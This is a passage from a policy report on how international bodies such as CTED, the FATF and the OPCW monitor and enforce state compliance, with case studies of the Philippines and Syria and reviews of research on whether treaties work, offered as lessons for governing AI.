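Fink also writes that the consensus behind the Council's counter-terrorism work broke down in 2021, and that the pandemic and the war in Ukraine seem to have made the committee less active. Even so, the Council unanimously renewed CTED's mandate on 29 December 2025, for three years rather than four as before. The vote suggests that governments that agree on little else still find CTED useful, or at least don't object to it.

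A more serious objection is that the system may help governments repress their critics. UN members have never agreed on a legal definition of terrorism, so each state writes its own. Praxl-Tabuchi, Schwartz and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Incremental Reform*, a report from the Global Center on Cooperative Security, argue that the lack of a shared definition made consensus at the UN possible but also allowed widespread abuse. They quote Ben Saul, the UN's special rapporteur on human rights and counter-terrorism, as saying that "regrettably, the UN has been part of the problem". Between June 2023 and June 2025, Saul and other UN experts sent 232 letters about abuses linked to counter-terrorism, covering more than 17 million alleged victims.

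Such figures don't isolate the UN's effect. Authoritarian governments jailed journalists long before 2001, and without terrorism laws they would find other charges. But resolution 1373 gives them a respectable reason to pass a sweeping law, and reviewers may then record that law as progress. CTED can meet local activists during a visit only if the host government agrees. Bonnefont and colleagues heard that CTED often meets none, or only groups the government likes. CTED's reports routinely include the findings of UN human rights bodies, but many people the Global Center consulted thought these recommendations seldom changed what a state did.

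Meanwhile the bureaucracy has grown. The number of UN entities working under counter-terrorism mandates rose from three in 2006 to 23 in 2025. The total is 46 if every member of the UN's coordination arrangement is counted, including a few outside organisations. Funding has risen by more than 350 per cent since 2006. A separate UN Office of Counter-Terrorism, which the General Assembly created in 2017, runs training programmes and had received $402 million by May 2025. The Assembly's periodic resolution on counter-terrorism strategy grew from 14 operative paragraphs in 2008 to 123 in 2023. All of this is output, in Tallberg and colleagues' terms. Praxl-Tabuchi and colleagues are not neutral observers, since they want money and authority moved towards protecting human rights, but UN documents and budgets support their account of the growth.

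### How the Task Force rates and lists countries

The G7 countries, the European Commission and eight other governments set up the FATF in 1989 to fight the laundering of drug money. It was not created by a treaty, and its 40 recommendations are not legally binding. They include requiring banks to check who their customers are and report suspicious payments. Most countries have never been FATF members, but nearly all have promised to follow its recommendations through one of nine regional bodies. Some researchers want to copy this arrangement for AI, with a body that certifies how well countries regulate the technology.

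The FATF's main review is a mutual evaluation, a form of peer review. *Do Warnings Change Behavior?* (Lagarda and Verastegui, 2026), a study for the Inter-American Development Bank, describes the steps. The FATF's secretariat agrees a timetable with the country at least six months before the visit and usually picks a team of five experts, including specialists in law, finance and police work. The country sends its laws and data in advance. The team then spends about ten working days there, roughly twice as long as CTED does. Drafting and argument take at least another 27 weeks, during which the country can contest its marks. The plenary, the meeting of all the FATF's members, makes the final decision on the report.

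The report gives the country one of four marks on each recommendation, from compliant to non-compliant, and separately rates how well the system works in practice. The FATF publishes both the marks and the ratings. In the fourth round of evaluations, which preceded the current one, a country became eligible for listing if it received at least twenty failing marks out of forty or refused to let the FATF publish the results. By contrast, a state can keep a CTED report secret indefinitely.

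A country with poor ratings normally has about a year to improve. If it does too little, the plenary can place it under "increased monitoring", known as the grey list. The FATF's *Jurisdictions under Increased Monitoring* (2022) defines this as a commitment by the country to fix named deficiencies within agreed timeframes. The FATF updates its lists every February, June and October. A country leaves the grey list once it has completed its tasks and a visiting team has confirmed the changes. The black list is for countries that do not cooperate, and the FATF has called for full countermeasures only against Iran and North Korea.

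The Task Force's plenary decides by consensus, but a single member cannot block a decision. In February 2018 Turkey was reportedly the last member to oppose listing Pakistan, and the listing went ahead.

Grey-listing a country gives banks a quick way to tell which customers are risky, though it does not forbid any transaction. Banks need this because regulators fine banks that handle dirty money, and those fines came to close to $2 billion in 2021. A bank may ask more questions about payments from a grey-listed country, delay them, charge more for them or close the accounts that the country's banks hold with it. These market penalties do not require a vote in the Security Council.

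### The Philippines, on and off the list twice

The FATF first put the Philippines on the grey list in 2010. Foreign banks barely reacted until the FATF threatened a more serious listing, after which their lending to the country fell sharply, as the political scientist Julia Morse recounted in a talk at the UCLA Burkle Center. Sending money home also became much more expensive for the millions of Filipinos who work abroad, and the companies that carry their remittances lobbied for reform. In June 2012 the government enacted a law against terrorist financing, and the country left the list a year later.

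In 2016 thieves who had hacked the accounts of Bangladesh's central bank moved much of the $81 million they stole through casinos in Manila, which Philippine money-laundering law did not yet cover. The Philippine government extended the law to casinos in 2017, but a poor evaluation two years later led to a second grey-listing, in June 2021. This time most of the tasks were about enforcing the law. The country had to supervise the agents who bring high-stakes gamblers to its casinos, punish unregistered remittance firms and prosecute more cases of terrorist financing. FATF's *Jurisdictions under Increased Monitoring* (2025) records that the Philippines left the list on 21 February 2025, after 44 months.

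The first episode looks like a success for the list. The second suggests that the 2012 law had left much undone, although the FATF had also raised its standards in the meantime.

### Does listing change the law?

In *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing*, Morse (2019) examines why countries strengthened their laws against terrorist financing when they did. In 2001 fewer than ten countries had made it a crime to finance terrorism. Governments passed many laws soon after the September 11 attacks, but most had big gaps, and by 2009 only about twenty countries had strong ones. About six years later more than a hundred did. The FATF published the first of its current lists in February 2010, and Morse attributes much of the change to how banks and investors reacted to the lists.

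To test this, Morse tracked when listed and unlisted countries adopted a comprehensive law. After 60 months, an unlisted country had about a 25 per cent chance of having such a law, while nearly all listed countries had one. Listed countries were eight times likelier to legislate, which presumably refers to the chance in any given month, since eight times 25 per cent would exceed 100 per cent. The other figures fit that reading, because a steady monthly chance of 0.48 per cent produces a 25 per cent chance over 60 months, and a monthly chance eight times as large produces about 90 per cent.

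The FATF lists the countries with the weakest systems, which could bias the comparison. In 2009 none of the countries it went on to list had a strong law, against about 20 per cent of the rest, but if anything that should have made the listed countries slower to adopt one. The comparison is still not entirely fair, because a listed country needed the law to leave the list and an unlisted one was under no such pressure. Morse's study shows that governments will pass a law that the FATF specifically demands. That is a real change in state behaviour, though not necessarily in what police and banks do afterwards.

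Two details support the idea that countries complied for financial reasons. The countries that complied fastest were those for which cross-border banking mattered most. Germany and Brazil, which the FATF did not list, were slower to adopt comprehensive laws than some of the countries it listed.

### Does money actually leave?

If banks enforce the FATF's rules, listing a country should reduce the flow of money into it. Morse found a fall of about 15 per cent in bank inflows between 2010 and 2015, but only ten of the 39 countries in that sample had been on the grey list.

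Kida and Paetzold (2021), in *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*, a working paper from the International Monetary Fund (IMF), used a larger sample of 81 mostly emerging and developing economies between 2000 and 2017, 28 of which had been on the list. The difficulty is that countries with weak financial controls often have other problems that frighten investors. In simplified form, Kida and Paetzold estimated

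capital inflow = α × listed + controls + country effect + error,

where "listed" equals 1 in the quarters around a listing and 0 otherwise, and α is the effect of being on the list. They started with 2,842 possible controls, built from exchange rates, credit ratings, American interest rates and the like, which is far too many for an ordinary regression. So they used lasso, a machine-learning method that charges a penalty for complexity and drops variables that add little. They ran it once to find what predicts capital inflows and again to find what predicts listing, then kept every variable that either run selected. This reduces the risk of missing a factor that drives both.

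They found that grey-listing cut inflows by 7.6 per cent of quarterly GDP, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 4.6 to 10.5. A country that produces $25 billion a quarter would receive about $1.9 billion less in each quarter around the listing. This fall is comparable to what many emerging economies experienced in the global financial crisis. Foreign direct investment, portfolio investment and other flows such as bank loans each fell by about 3 to 3.6 per cent of GDP.

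There are reasons to be cautious about the size of the estimate. The quarters around a listing made up only 0.7 per cent of the observations. When Kida and Paetzold counted only one quarter on either side of the announcement instead of three, the estimate fell to 4.8 per cent. Looking separately at the raw pattern, they also saw money start to leave several quarters before the announcement, perhaps because local investors expected the listing or were worried about something else.

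Lagarda and Verastegui used data from 86 countries, 45 of which had been on the grey list, and found a much smaller fall in inflows, of 1.3 to 2.6 per cent of quarterly GDP. They also looked for a sudden break on the date a listing was published, which slower economic troubles should not cause, and found a drop of 1.2 to 1.4 percentage points. After a country left the list, inflows recovered only 40 to 70 per cent of the loss, probably because foreign banks are slow to reopen accounts they have closed.

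Some earlier studies found no consistent effect, and Lagarda and Verastegui acknowledge that results in this field depend heavily on which countries and listings researchers include. Listing probably reduces inflows, but the size of the reduction is uncertain and differs widely between countries. Governments may still act on the fear of a loss, whether or not it occurs. *Economic impact of FATF Greylisting* (2024), a La Trobe University study for the German development agency GIZ, observes that supporters of reform, including business and civil society groups in some countries, used warnings of economic harm to press governments to comply.

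### Who pays for compliance

*Estimating Money Laundering's Costs* (Nershi, 2024) reports that 96 per cent of states comply or largely comply with the FATF's rule on making money laundering a crime. Yet leaked files from HSBC's Swiss bank showed that its staff had helped clients hide €180.6 billion from tax authorities. In field experiments, banks often failed to screen customers as the law requires, and those in wealthy countries were among the worst. A government can write a law in a few months but needs years to train investigators and supervise thousands of firms. The FATF knows this, and its round of evaluations that began in late 2025 gives more weight to whether the rules work in practice.

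Banks can also react too strongly. If a small country brings in little profit, it may be cheaper to stop serving it than to check its customers. Morse said that Caribbean countries where four or five international banks used to operate now often have only one, which can charge what it likes. For a time, no foreign bank was willing to serve Vanuatu or Nauru. The FATF is only part of the cause, since banks also had to adapt to new capital rules. It has urged banks to judge customers one by one, but it cannot make them keep an account open.

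Charities have suffered similarly. For years the FATF's recommendations described non-profit organisations as "particularly vulnerable" to abuse by terrorists, and banks and governments treated them accordingly. The FATF dropped that wording in 2016, and in 2023 it told governments to restrict only groups that face a real risk. The Philippine case shows why the problem persists. The FATF had asked the country for more prosecutions and told it not to disrupt legitimate charities. Officials could report the number of prosecutions, but there was no record of the relief work that was prevented. In May 2024 the authorities froze the accounts of the Leyte Center for Development, a disaster-relief group, and rights organisations accused the government of bringing cases against aid workers and activists to get off the list.

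Small states have almost no say in the FATF's rules. About 40 members write them, and some 200 jurisdictions have promised to follow them. Morse gave the example of Fiji, which might reasonably ask why it needs the same laws as a major financial centre. In October 2024 the FATF changed its criteria to concentrate on richer countries and larger financial sectors and to give the least developed countries more time. That should help, although the members still write the rules.

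### How much was publicity, and how much was the penalty?

The years between 2001 and 2009 offer a rough test of how much binding orders and reviews achieve without new blacklistings. Every state was under a binding order to outlaw terrorist financing, and a UN committee was reviewing each state in private. By the middle of the decade, the FATF was also publishing its evaluations. Its earlier blacklist, which targeted money laundering, gained no new countries after 2001. The order, reviews and evaluations together produced about twenty strong laws. The number surged after 2010, when the FATF began to publish its current lists.

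A legal duty with private review achieved little in this area, and published ratings did not add much. But the list put a country's name in the financial press, gave its government a short set of tasks with deadlines, and led banks to reconsider their business there, all at the same time. Morse's finding about cross-border banking suggests that financial pressure mattered more than embarrassment. So does the Philippine experience, since the government legislated after lending had fallen. Neither shows how much of the effect came from the penalty and how much from clear instructions, which CTED could give more publicly without punishing anyone.

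The UN committee would find it hard to copy the FATF. If CTED published every report, some governments would stop inviting it. The Council could in theory order them to accept visits, but its permanent members would have to subject themselves and their allies to the same requirement. Publicity would also add pressure on states to pass laws against terrorism, which the UN has never defined. The FATF's record in the Philippines shows that penalties can worsen the effects of a flaw in the rule they enforce.

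Neither body can show that it has reduced terrorism. Morse reported that countries tend to suffer fewer and less deadly attacks after adopting a comprehensive law on terrorist financing, but warned that the law may not be the cause, because a government worried enough to legislate is probably taking other measures too. In 2025 the UN's own monitoring team judged the threat from Islamic State and al-Qaida to be "undiminished".

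The FATF's leverage also depends on which country is under review. Banks in New York, London and Frankfurt lose little business by cutting off a bank in Manila, but every bank needs dollars. In 2016 the FATF gave the United States its lowest rating for not making companies disclose their real owners, but it has never put the country on the grey list.

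## Chemical weapons inspectors and the Security Council veto

In November 2017 Russia used its Security Council veto to close an investigation that had blamed its ally Syria for poison gas attacks. Seven months later the members of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) voted to start a similar investigation of their own. Russia opposed it but could not stop it, because no state has a veto in the OPCW.

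### Declarations, inspections and destruction

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, forbids its 193 parties to make, hold or use chemical weapons and requires them to destroy any they have. It counts any toxic chemical as a weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted use and holds an amount that fits that use. A waterworks may therefore store chlorine, but an army that drops chlorine on a village has used a chemical weapon.

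Each party declares its weapons and weapons factories to the OPCW, and every year declares civilian plants that handle certain chemicals. The convention sorts these chemicals into three schedules. Schedule 1 covers substances with almost no peaceful use, such as the nerve agent sarin, while Schedule 3 covers chemicals that industry makes in bulk. The OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026) records 200 industry inspections in 39 countries in 2025. Of these, 11 were at Schedule 1 sites, 49 at Schedule 2 sites, 10 at Schedule 3 sites and 130 at other chemical plants.

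The American Chemical Society counted more than 5,000 declared industrial sites in 2014. At 200 inspections a year, the average site would be inspected about once every 25 years, though inspectors visit the riskiest sites far more often. Trapp (2019), in *Compliance Management Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, explains that the strict accounting the IAEA applies to nuclear material doesn't suit chemistry, so inspectors rely on risk assessment and spot checks.

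Inspectors monitor the destruction of weapons much more closely. According to India's National Authority for the Chemical Weapons Convention, declared stockpiles totalled 72,304 tonnes, and inspectors carried out 2,053 inspections at destruction sites. The United States finished destroying the last declared stockpile in July 2023, eleven years after the final deadline, which Russia also missed. Members had expected these delays in 2011 and chosen extra reporting and visits over penalties, an approach that worked, though slowly. The convention was not the only reason for the destruction, since the US Congress had ordered most of the American stockpile destroyed in 1985.

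### The search that nobody has requested

The convention provides challenge inspections for suspicions that routine visits cannot settle. Any member can demand, without a vote, a search of any site in another member's territory, and the other member has no right to refuse. The OPCW's 41-member Executive Council can stop the search only by a three-quarters vote (31 members) within 12 hours.

The inspected state gets at least 12 hours' notice before the inspectors arrive in the country. It must bring them to the edge of the site within 36 hours of their arrival and let them in within 108 hours. They then have up to 84 hours inside. The state may cover equipment that has nothing to do with chemical weapons, but it must try to answer the inspectors' concerns in some other way.

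No state has requested a challenge inspection in nearly thirty years, although the OPCW completed a trial inspection in the United States in 2001. According to Trapp, governments seem to have feared the political risks, and a failed inspection could also have damaged the mechanism. The accusing state must name a site, which may expose its intelligence sources. If the inspectors find nothing, the accused state can claim that they have cleared it. It may also demand an inspection of the accuser in return.

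In April 2018 the United States, Britain and France bombed three Syrian sites a week after a chlorine attack on the town of Douma. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that they should have asked for an inspection instead. A 2013 decision on Syria gave them an even stronger option. It required inspectors to visit any site that a member linked to the Syrian programme, unless the OPCW's Director-General thought the visit unwarranted or consultations settled the matter, and the Executive Council could not stop the visit. Nobody used either option, so weak legal rights were probably not what held governments back.

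### Syria's declared stockpile

On 21 August 2013 a sarin attack killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, on the edge of Damascus. The United States threatened air strikes, then agreed with Russia on a plan to remove Syria's chemical weapons. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention on 14 September. On 27 September the Executive Council of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons ordered the destruction of the weapons, and the UN Security Council made the order binding.

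Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. The last of them left the country on 23 June 2014, and other states destroyed the chemicals, partly on board an American ship. The OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026) confirms that all these chemicals and the 27 production facilities Syria had declared were destroyed. Syria gave up weapons it would almost certainly have kept otherwise, but the threat of force and Russian pressure were major reasons.

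But Syria had not declared everything, and reports of chlorine attacks began in 2014. The Director-General set up one team to check the declaration and another to find out whether anyone had used chemical weapons. Both worked with Syria's consent and without terms of reference negotiated among the members. Trapp writes that this left them open to accusations of bias. The second team could determine that an attack had happened but not who had carried it out.

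### The vetoes of 2017

To fill that gap, the Security Council voted unanimously in August 2015 to create the Joint Investigative Mechanism, which the UN and the OPCW ran together. Its job was attribution, which means officially determining who carried out a prohibited act. By October 2016 it had blamed Syrian forces for three chlorine attacks and Islamic State for an attack with mustard agent. In February 2017, Russia and China vetoed sanctions based on these findings.

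Sarin killed more than 80 people in the Syrian town of Khan Shaykhun in April 2017. On 24 October, Russia vetoed an extension of the investigators' mandate, although 11 of the Security Council's 15 members voted for it. Two days later, the investigators issued their report on the attack, which blamed Syria. Russia vetoed two more extensions in November, one for only 30 days, and the investigation closed.

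Russia objected that the investigators had never visited Khan Shaykhun and had relied on samples that others had collected. This was a weakness in the investigation, though the town was too dangerous to visit. The weakness was a reason to seek better access, but closing the investigation made that impossible.

### The OPCW gets the power to assign blame

The OPCW's Executive Council could not agree on a response to the report either. But the Conference, where every member has a vote, can decide by a two-thirds majority of those voting if it fails to reach consensus. After attackers used a nerve agent against a former Russian spy in Salisbury, England, in March 2018, Britain pressed for a special session. On 27 June the Conference voted 82 to 24 to let the OPCW identify who was behind chemical attacks in Syria.

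The motion needed 71 of the 106 votes cast and received 82. The states in favour made up only about 42 per cent of the membership, but absences and abstentions did not count. Opponents argued that the decision in effect amended the convention without following the amendment procedure, and that it took over the Security Council's role. They failed to stop the new team's funding later that year, when the budget passed by 99 votes to 27.

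By January 2026 the team had issued five reports on seven attacks, blaming the Syrian air force for six and Islamic State for one. After the first report, in 2020, the Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to declare the facilities behind three of the attacks, declare its remaining weapons and resolve the gaps in its original declaration, but Syria did none of these. The Council's decision had passed by 29 votes to 3, one more than the 28 it needed.

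In April 2021 the Conference suspended Syria's right to vote and to stand for the Executive Council, the first time the OPCW had punished a member this way, according to Newsday (2026). Asharq Al-Awsat reported the vote as 87 to 15, with 34 abstentions. The penalty did Syria little harm, and Reuters later called it "largely symbolic". The government still did not comply. Reports of new attacks became rare after 2019, but by then the government had retaken most of the country, so it is hard to credit the OPCW with the decline.

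### After the change of government

Rebels overthrew President Bashar al-Assad in December 2024, and the new government invited the inspectors back. In May 2026 the OPCW reported that 19 of the 26 problems it had found in Syria's declarations were unresolved, and that more than 100 undeclared sites might have been part of the programme. The inspectors had visited just over 20 of those sites. Syria had also handed over more than 50,000 pages of documents.

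Even a cooperative government can lose evidence. In January 2026 inspectors went to a base near Aleppo to examine 75 undeclared cylinders that they had asked Syria to keep in place. The OPCW records that the cylinders were gone. Syrian officials first said they did not know where the cylinders were, then said that someone had taken them away on 24 December and that a local scrapyard had reportedly destroyed them.

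The search went better in May, when inspectors found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets, which Syria added to its declaration in June. In August inspectors verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs, the first such destruction in Syria since 2014. The munitions were empty, as an American diplomat said in the meeting transcript *The situation in the Middle East* (United Nations, 2026). *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from ousted regime* (Ibrahim, 2026) reports that inspectors also identified suspected weapons equipment in early November. On 26 November Syria announced the destruction of a first chemical missile under OPCW verification, according to *La Syrie démantèle l'héritage des armes chimiques* (Shatta, 2026).

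The 2021 decision required Syria to complete everything the Executive Council had demanded before it could regain its rights. In November 2025 the Conference relaxed that condition and let the Council decide in the light of "any progress made". Syria had still completed none of the demands in May 2026, but it regained its rights by consensus on 9 July. Rewarding a new government for opening its sites was sensible, even though the work was far from finished. But this access came from a revolution, after seven years in which the OPCW's findings and penalties had failed to secure it.

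The findings were still useful. The inspectors returned with a list of unanswered questions, and the OPCW shares its evidence with a UN body that helps prosecutors build criminal cases. In September 2026 Syria said it was preparing its first court hearing over the use of chemical weapons.

### The panel on North Korea

A Russian veto ended another UN monitoring body in 2024. Since 2009 a panel of up to eight experts had investigated breaches of the sanctions on North Korea. By early 2024 it was looking into North Korean arms shipments to Russia. On 28 March Russia vetoed the renewal of the panel's mandate, with 13 members in favour and China abstaining. Russia had wanted the Council to put an end date on the sanctions themselves. The panel closed on 30 April.

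The sanctions remain in force because they last until the Council votes to end them, and the United States, Britain or France could veto that decision. The panel's mandate would expire unless the Council renewed it, so Russia could remove the monitors on its own but not the sanctions.

In October 2024 eleven countries formed a replacement, the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team. They are the United States, South Korea, Japan, Britain, France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Their first report, in May 2025, covered military cooperation between North Korea and Russia. The second, in October 2025, estimated that North Korean hackers had stolen at least $2.8 billion in cryptocurrency since January 2024.

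The new team can publish without Russian or Chinese approval. The UN panel could not always do so, and China blocked official publication of its 2011 report. But the panel included Russian and Chinese experts, which made its findings harder to dismiss as American propaganda. The new team has no UN mandate and consists only of the United States and its allies.

### Same states, different rules

| Date | Body | Proposal | For | Against | Abstained | Result |
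|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 October 2017 | Security Council | Extend the joint Syria investigation | 11 | 2 | 2 | Vetoed |
| 27 June 2018 | OPCW Conference | Let the OPCW attribute attacks in Syria | 82 | 24 | not counted | Passed |
| 9 July 2020 | OPCW Executive Council | Give Syria 90 days to comply | 29 | 3 | 9 | Passed |
| 21 April 2021 | OPCW Conference | Suspend Syria's rights | 87 | 15 | 34 | Passed |
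| 28 March 2024 | Security Council | Renew the North Korea panel | 13 | 1 | 1 | Vetoed |

Both Security Council proposals would have passed under the OPCW Conference's two-thirds rule, with 11 of 13 votes and 13 of 14. If Russia and China had held vetoes at the OPCW, all three OPCW decisions would have failed, because both countries voted against each of them. Technical skill doesn't explain the different outcomes, since OPCW staff had worked on the joint investigation that Russia closed, and the later team used much the same methods and laboratories.

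Majority voting has drawbacks. For its first fifteen years, the Executive Council decided almost everything by consensus, which delayed hard decisions but kept members united. After the 2018 vote, a conference to review the convention failed to agree on a final document. China Daily (2025) quotes a Chinese diplomat's complaint that "calling for a vote is increasingly defaulted to". Still, no member has left the convention, and Russia joined in welcoming the restoration of Syria's rights.

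The 2018 decision also applies in full only to Syria. In Ukraine, the OPCW has confirmed that battlefield samples contained CS, a riot-control gas that the convention bans in warfare, but it has no mandate to say who used the gas. In March 2026, the Director-General told members that the OPCW could not investigate alleged attacks in Sudan on its own initiative. The members would have to make another decision for each new country.

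### Why chemical weapons were an easier case

Most governments gave up little when they joined the convention. Gas drifts with the wind, and trained soldiers have masks and protective suits, so gas works best against civilians and poorly equipped fighters. Only eight members ever declared a stockpile. States might have defended the veto much harder if the OPCW had been inspecting weapons they expected to need.

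The chemical industry also supported the treaty. Companies helped negotiators design inspections that would protect trade secrets, and the main American trade association lobbied the US Senate to ratify. They had a commercial reason, since the convention restricts trade in listed chemicals with countries that stay outside it. In Diplomat Magazine's *The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) today* (2015), the OPCW's then Director-General credits the industry's cooperation with a key role in preventing new chemical weapons. An inspectorate for military AI would start from a harder position, because armies are buying more AI and some of the companies subject to inspection are selling it to them.

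## What studies of many treaties and organisations find

A few well-known cases, such as the nuclear, chemical and counter-terrorism bodies, are a poor guide to how treaties and organisations usually perform, so researchers have compared dozens or hundreds of them. Most of their data come from trade, the environment and human rights. Much of the standard advice on designing a security body is therefore based on evidence from other fields.

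### Fifty-three treaties

In 2022 Steven Hoffman, Mathieu Poirier and colleagues published the first systematic review of whether treaties achieve their aims, in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences. Poirier describes the search in Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work*. The team went through about 24,000 records and found 224 relevant studies, but only about 82 gave enough detail to combine. They analysed 53 of the more than 250,000 treaties in existence.

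The original studies measured things as different as child labour and trade, so the team converted each result to a common scale:

Z = estimated effect ÷ standard error.

A value above about 2 or below about -2 is unlikely to arise by chance. The researchers then averaged the values for each subject and used regression to see which treaty features went with higher values.

*Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, Poirier and Hoffman's summary of the results for policymakers, reports that only trade and finance treaties consistently had their intended effects. Treaties in the other five fields, including security, had no measurable effect. Outside trade and finance, enforcement, such as financial sanctions or expulsion from a treaty body, was the only design choice associated with better results. Procedures for complaints, oversight and transparency made no detectable difference.

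The enforcement finding fits the history of the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), but the poor result for security treaties is less reliable than it appears. Z depends on the amount of data as well as the size of the effect. A study with four times as many observations has about half the standard error, so the same effect produces about twice the Z. Trade economists have decades of figures for almost every pair of countries, while scholars of nuclear weapons have only a few dozen programmes to study. Although their title is worded less cautiously, Poirier and Hoffman acknowledge that some treaties may lack rigorous research.

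The finding on oversight is also easy to misread, because inspections may achieve little on their own and still be essential to enforcement. A breach has to be detected before anyone can punish it. A study of oversight alone would count North Korea's bomb as a failure of inspection, even though the IAEA had caught the breach.

### States choose which treaties to join

A treaty can have perfect compliance and no effect. In a hypothetical world of 100 states, 80 have never wanted a certain weapon, and all 80 join a treaty banning it. The other 20 want the weapon and stay out, and ten of them build it. Every member complies, and members also compare well with non-members, half of which have the weapon. But the same ten states would have built it without the treaty.

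Now suppose that eight of the twenty join because members get access to reactor fuel. One of the eight builds the weapon in secret, and six of the twelve outsiders build it openly. Compliance falls to 87 of 88 members, or about 99 per cent. To estimate the treaty's effect, a researcher should compare only the twenty states that wanted the weapon. Among these, one in eight members built it, compared with one in two outsiders. If the eight would otherwise have behaved like the outsiders, four of them would have built it, so the treaty stopped three.

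That assumption may well be wrong. The eight that joined may have been the least determined of the twenty to build the weapon. Perhaps only one of them would have built it even without the treaty, in which case the treaty again achieved nothing, and the figures would be the same.

The main difficulty in judging the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) is that researchers cannot assign membership at random or observe what would have happened without the treaty. *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, reviews thirteen earlier statistical studies. Six linked the treaty to less proliferation, and seven found mixed results or no significant link.

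In a 2016 article, Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to correct for the problem by matching. They estimated how likely each state was to have ratified the NPT in each year, given its circumstances, then paired members with non-members that were very similar on this and other measures. They estimated that a state had a 6.65 per cent chance of pursuing nuclear weapons in a given year if it was outside the treaty, and a 1.14 per cent chance if it was inside.

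Matching can only account for what researchers can observe, and a government that wants a bomb has reason to hide it. Fuhrmann and Lupu calculated that a missing factor would have to be quite large to reverse their result, but this doesn't rule one out. The dates of secret programmes are also uncertain, and with so few cases, reclassifying a handful can change the result. CSIS concludes that the question may be impossible to settle statistically. Even if the estimate is right, it can't separate the effect of the treaty from that of the inspections and fuel supplies that come with membership. The estimate is still the best statistical evidence that a security treaty changed what states did.

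Selection may also explain why studies in the 2022 review found larger effects when they measured from signing than from ratification or entry into force. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that the negotiations themselves change governments' minds. But a government may equally well sign because it has already decided to change its policy.

A treaty that only sorts states by their intentions could still be useful. Kaplow (2015) argues that several such agreements together give governments information about one another that they can act on. A state that joins one treaty but refuses three related ones reveals more than its one signature would alone.

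### Help or penalties

*On Compliance* (Chayes and Chayes, 1993) is the classic statement of the managerial school, which Downs, Rocke and Barsoom were answering. Chayes and Chayes assume that states generally tend to keep their treaties, but admit that nobody can prove it. To show how hard it is to calculate a compliance rate, they cite Iraq, which kept its obligation to respect its borders with Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia but invaded Iran and Kuwait.

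Chayes and Chayes give practical reasons for the assumption. Officials don't have time to recalculate the value of every treaty, so they follow the rule unless something important changes. Governments also negotiate the text to suit their interests before they sign, and sometimes revise their view of those interests during the negotiations. Chayes and Chayes blame most breaches on vague rules or weak administration. They prefer help to punishment, which is expensive and which only powerful states can impose. They also expect openness to deter deliberate cheating, because a state likely to be caught has less to gain.

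Downs and colleagues think most treaties require too little of their members to need penalties, but they reply that there is hardly any evidence that help alone can sustain a demanding treaty. In their model, a penalty is large enough if it at least cancels out the violator's gain, even if it is smaller than the harm done to others.

The evidence would favour Chayes and Chayes if breaches occurred mostly in badly run states or under vague clauses, and became rarer once those states got help. The crucial test would be whether a demanding treaty could survive without penalties. Downs and colleagues would be supported if rich, capable governments also broke rules as the rules became more demanding, and complied again when a penalty was introduced.

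The security cases are mixed. Russia and the United States eventually destroyed their declared chemical weapons, although nobody punished them for missing the deadlines. In Morse's study, by contrast, strong laws against terrorist financing became common only after the FATF began its current listings, though the FATF's clear instructions may explain part of the change. Iran, North Korea and Assad's Syria understood the rules and had the expertise to follow them.

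The managerial school may well be right about most breaches. But if 95 of 100 violations are late reports and five are secret weapons programmes, a security body has to be judged mainly on those five, which help is unlikely to fix.

### Organisations that exist mostly on paper

Eilstrup-Sangiovanni (2020), in *Death of International Organizations*, found that 218 of the 561 intergovernmental organisations that states had created since 1815 no longer existed. Many others still exist but do little. Gray (2018), in *Life, Death, or Zombie?*, estimated how many, using data on 70 economic organisations from 1948 to 2013.

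Gray counted an organisation as dead in any year when the standard yearbook left it out or listed it as inactive. An organisation that still operated counted as alive if its members traded with each other at least as much as a "gravity model" predicted from the size of their economies, the distance between them and ties such as a common language. If they traded less, it was a "zombie". About 52 per cent were alive, 38 per cent were zombies and 10 per cent were dead.

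The trade test is crude because neighbours that export the same crops will trade little however good their organisation is. It also doesn't measure the work of organisations that change their purpose. The Economic Community of West African States never did much for trade but moved into security in 1990, and many experts consider its peacekeeping the most effective in Africa. Gray later proposed comparing an organisation's meetings and activities with its own past record, which would suit security bodies better. The 38 per cent figure comes from economic organisations, so it should not be used as the failure rate of arms inspectorates.

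Gray also looked at what helped organisations survive. Those whose staff had more independence in practice did better, on a scale from no shared institutions to a secretariat that makes the main decisions. Organisations with headquarters in places where people wanted to live also did better. The idea is that good officials avoid hard postings if they can. Gray measured how desirable a location was by the extra pay the US State Department gives its staff for hardship, which was nothing in Brussels and 50 per cent in Freetown.

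The Association of Southeast Asian Nations is one exception. Gray classes it as alive, although its secretariat has almost no power and is in Jakarta, which has a 25 per cent hardship rate. Governments may also give independence to the bodies they already want to succeed. Gray tried to allow for this by controlling for how similarly members voted at the UN. Location does little to distinguish the main security bodies, since Vienna, The Hague, Paris and New York are all attractive places to work.

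### Which designs suit security agreements

The 2022 review also found that treaties tended to have weaker effects when more countries had negotiated them, perhaps because each extra country asked for another concession. Most of that evidence comes from outside security, but three studies from 2026 use Uppsala University's database of 128 arms control agreements. All three are quick first analyses from a two-day research event.

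Wan, Miars and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Quantify*, scored 31 of the agreements from 0 to 100 on features such as how deep inspectors' access goes and whether a state can delay them. The highest scores went to treaties between Washington and Moscow, led by the START I nuclear treaty at 59. The Biological Weapons Convention scored 19. The team concludes that agreements among many states have weaker verification even when the weapons are equally dangerous. The 2015 Iran deal, with seven states and the European Union, is an exception at 49. The team chose the weights for the features itself, and they produce some strange results, such as a score of only 17 for the Antarctic Treaty, which lets members inspect one another's stations at any time.

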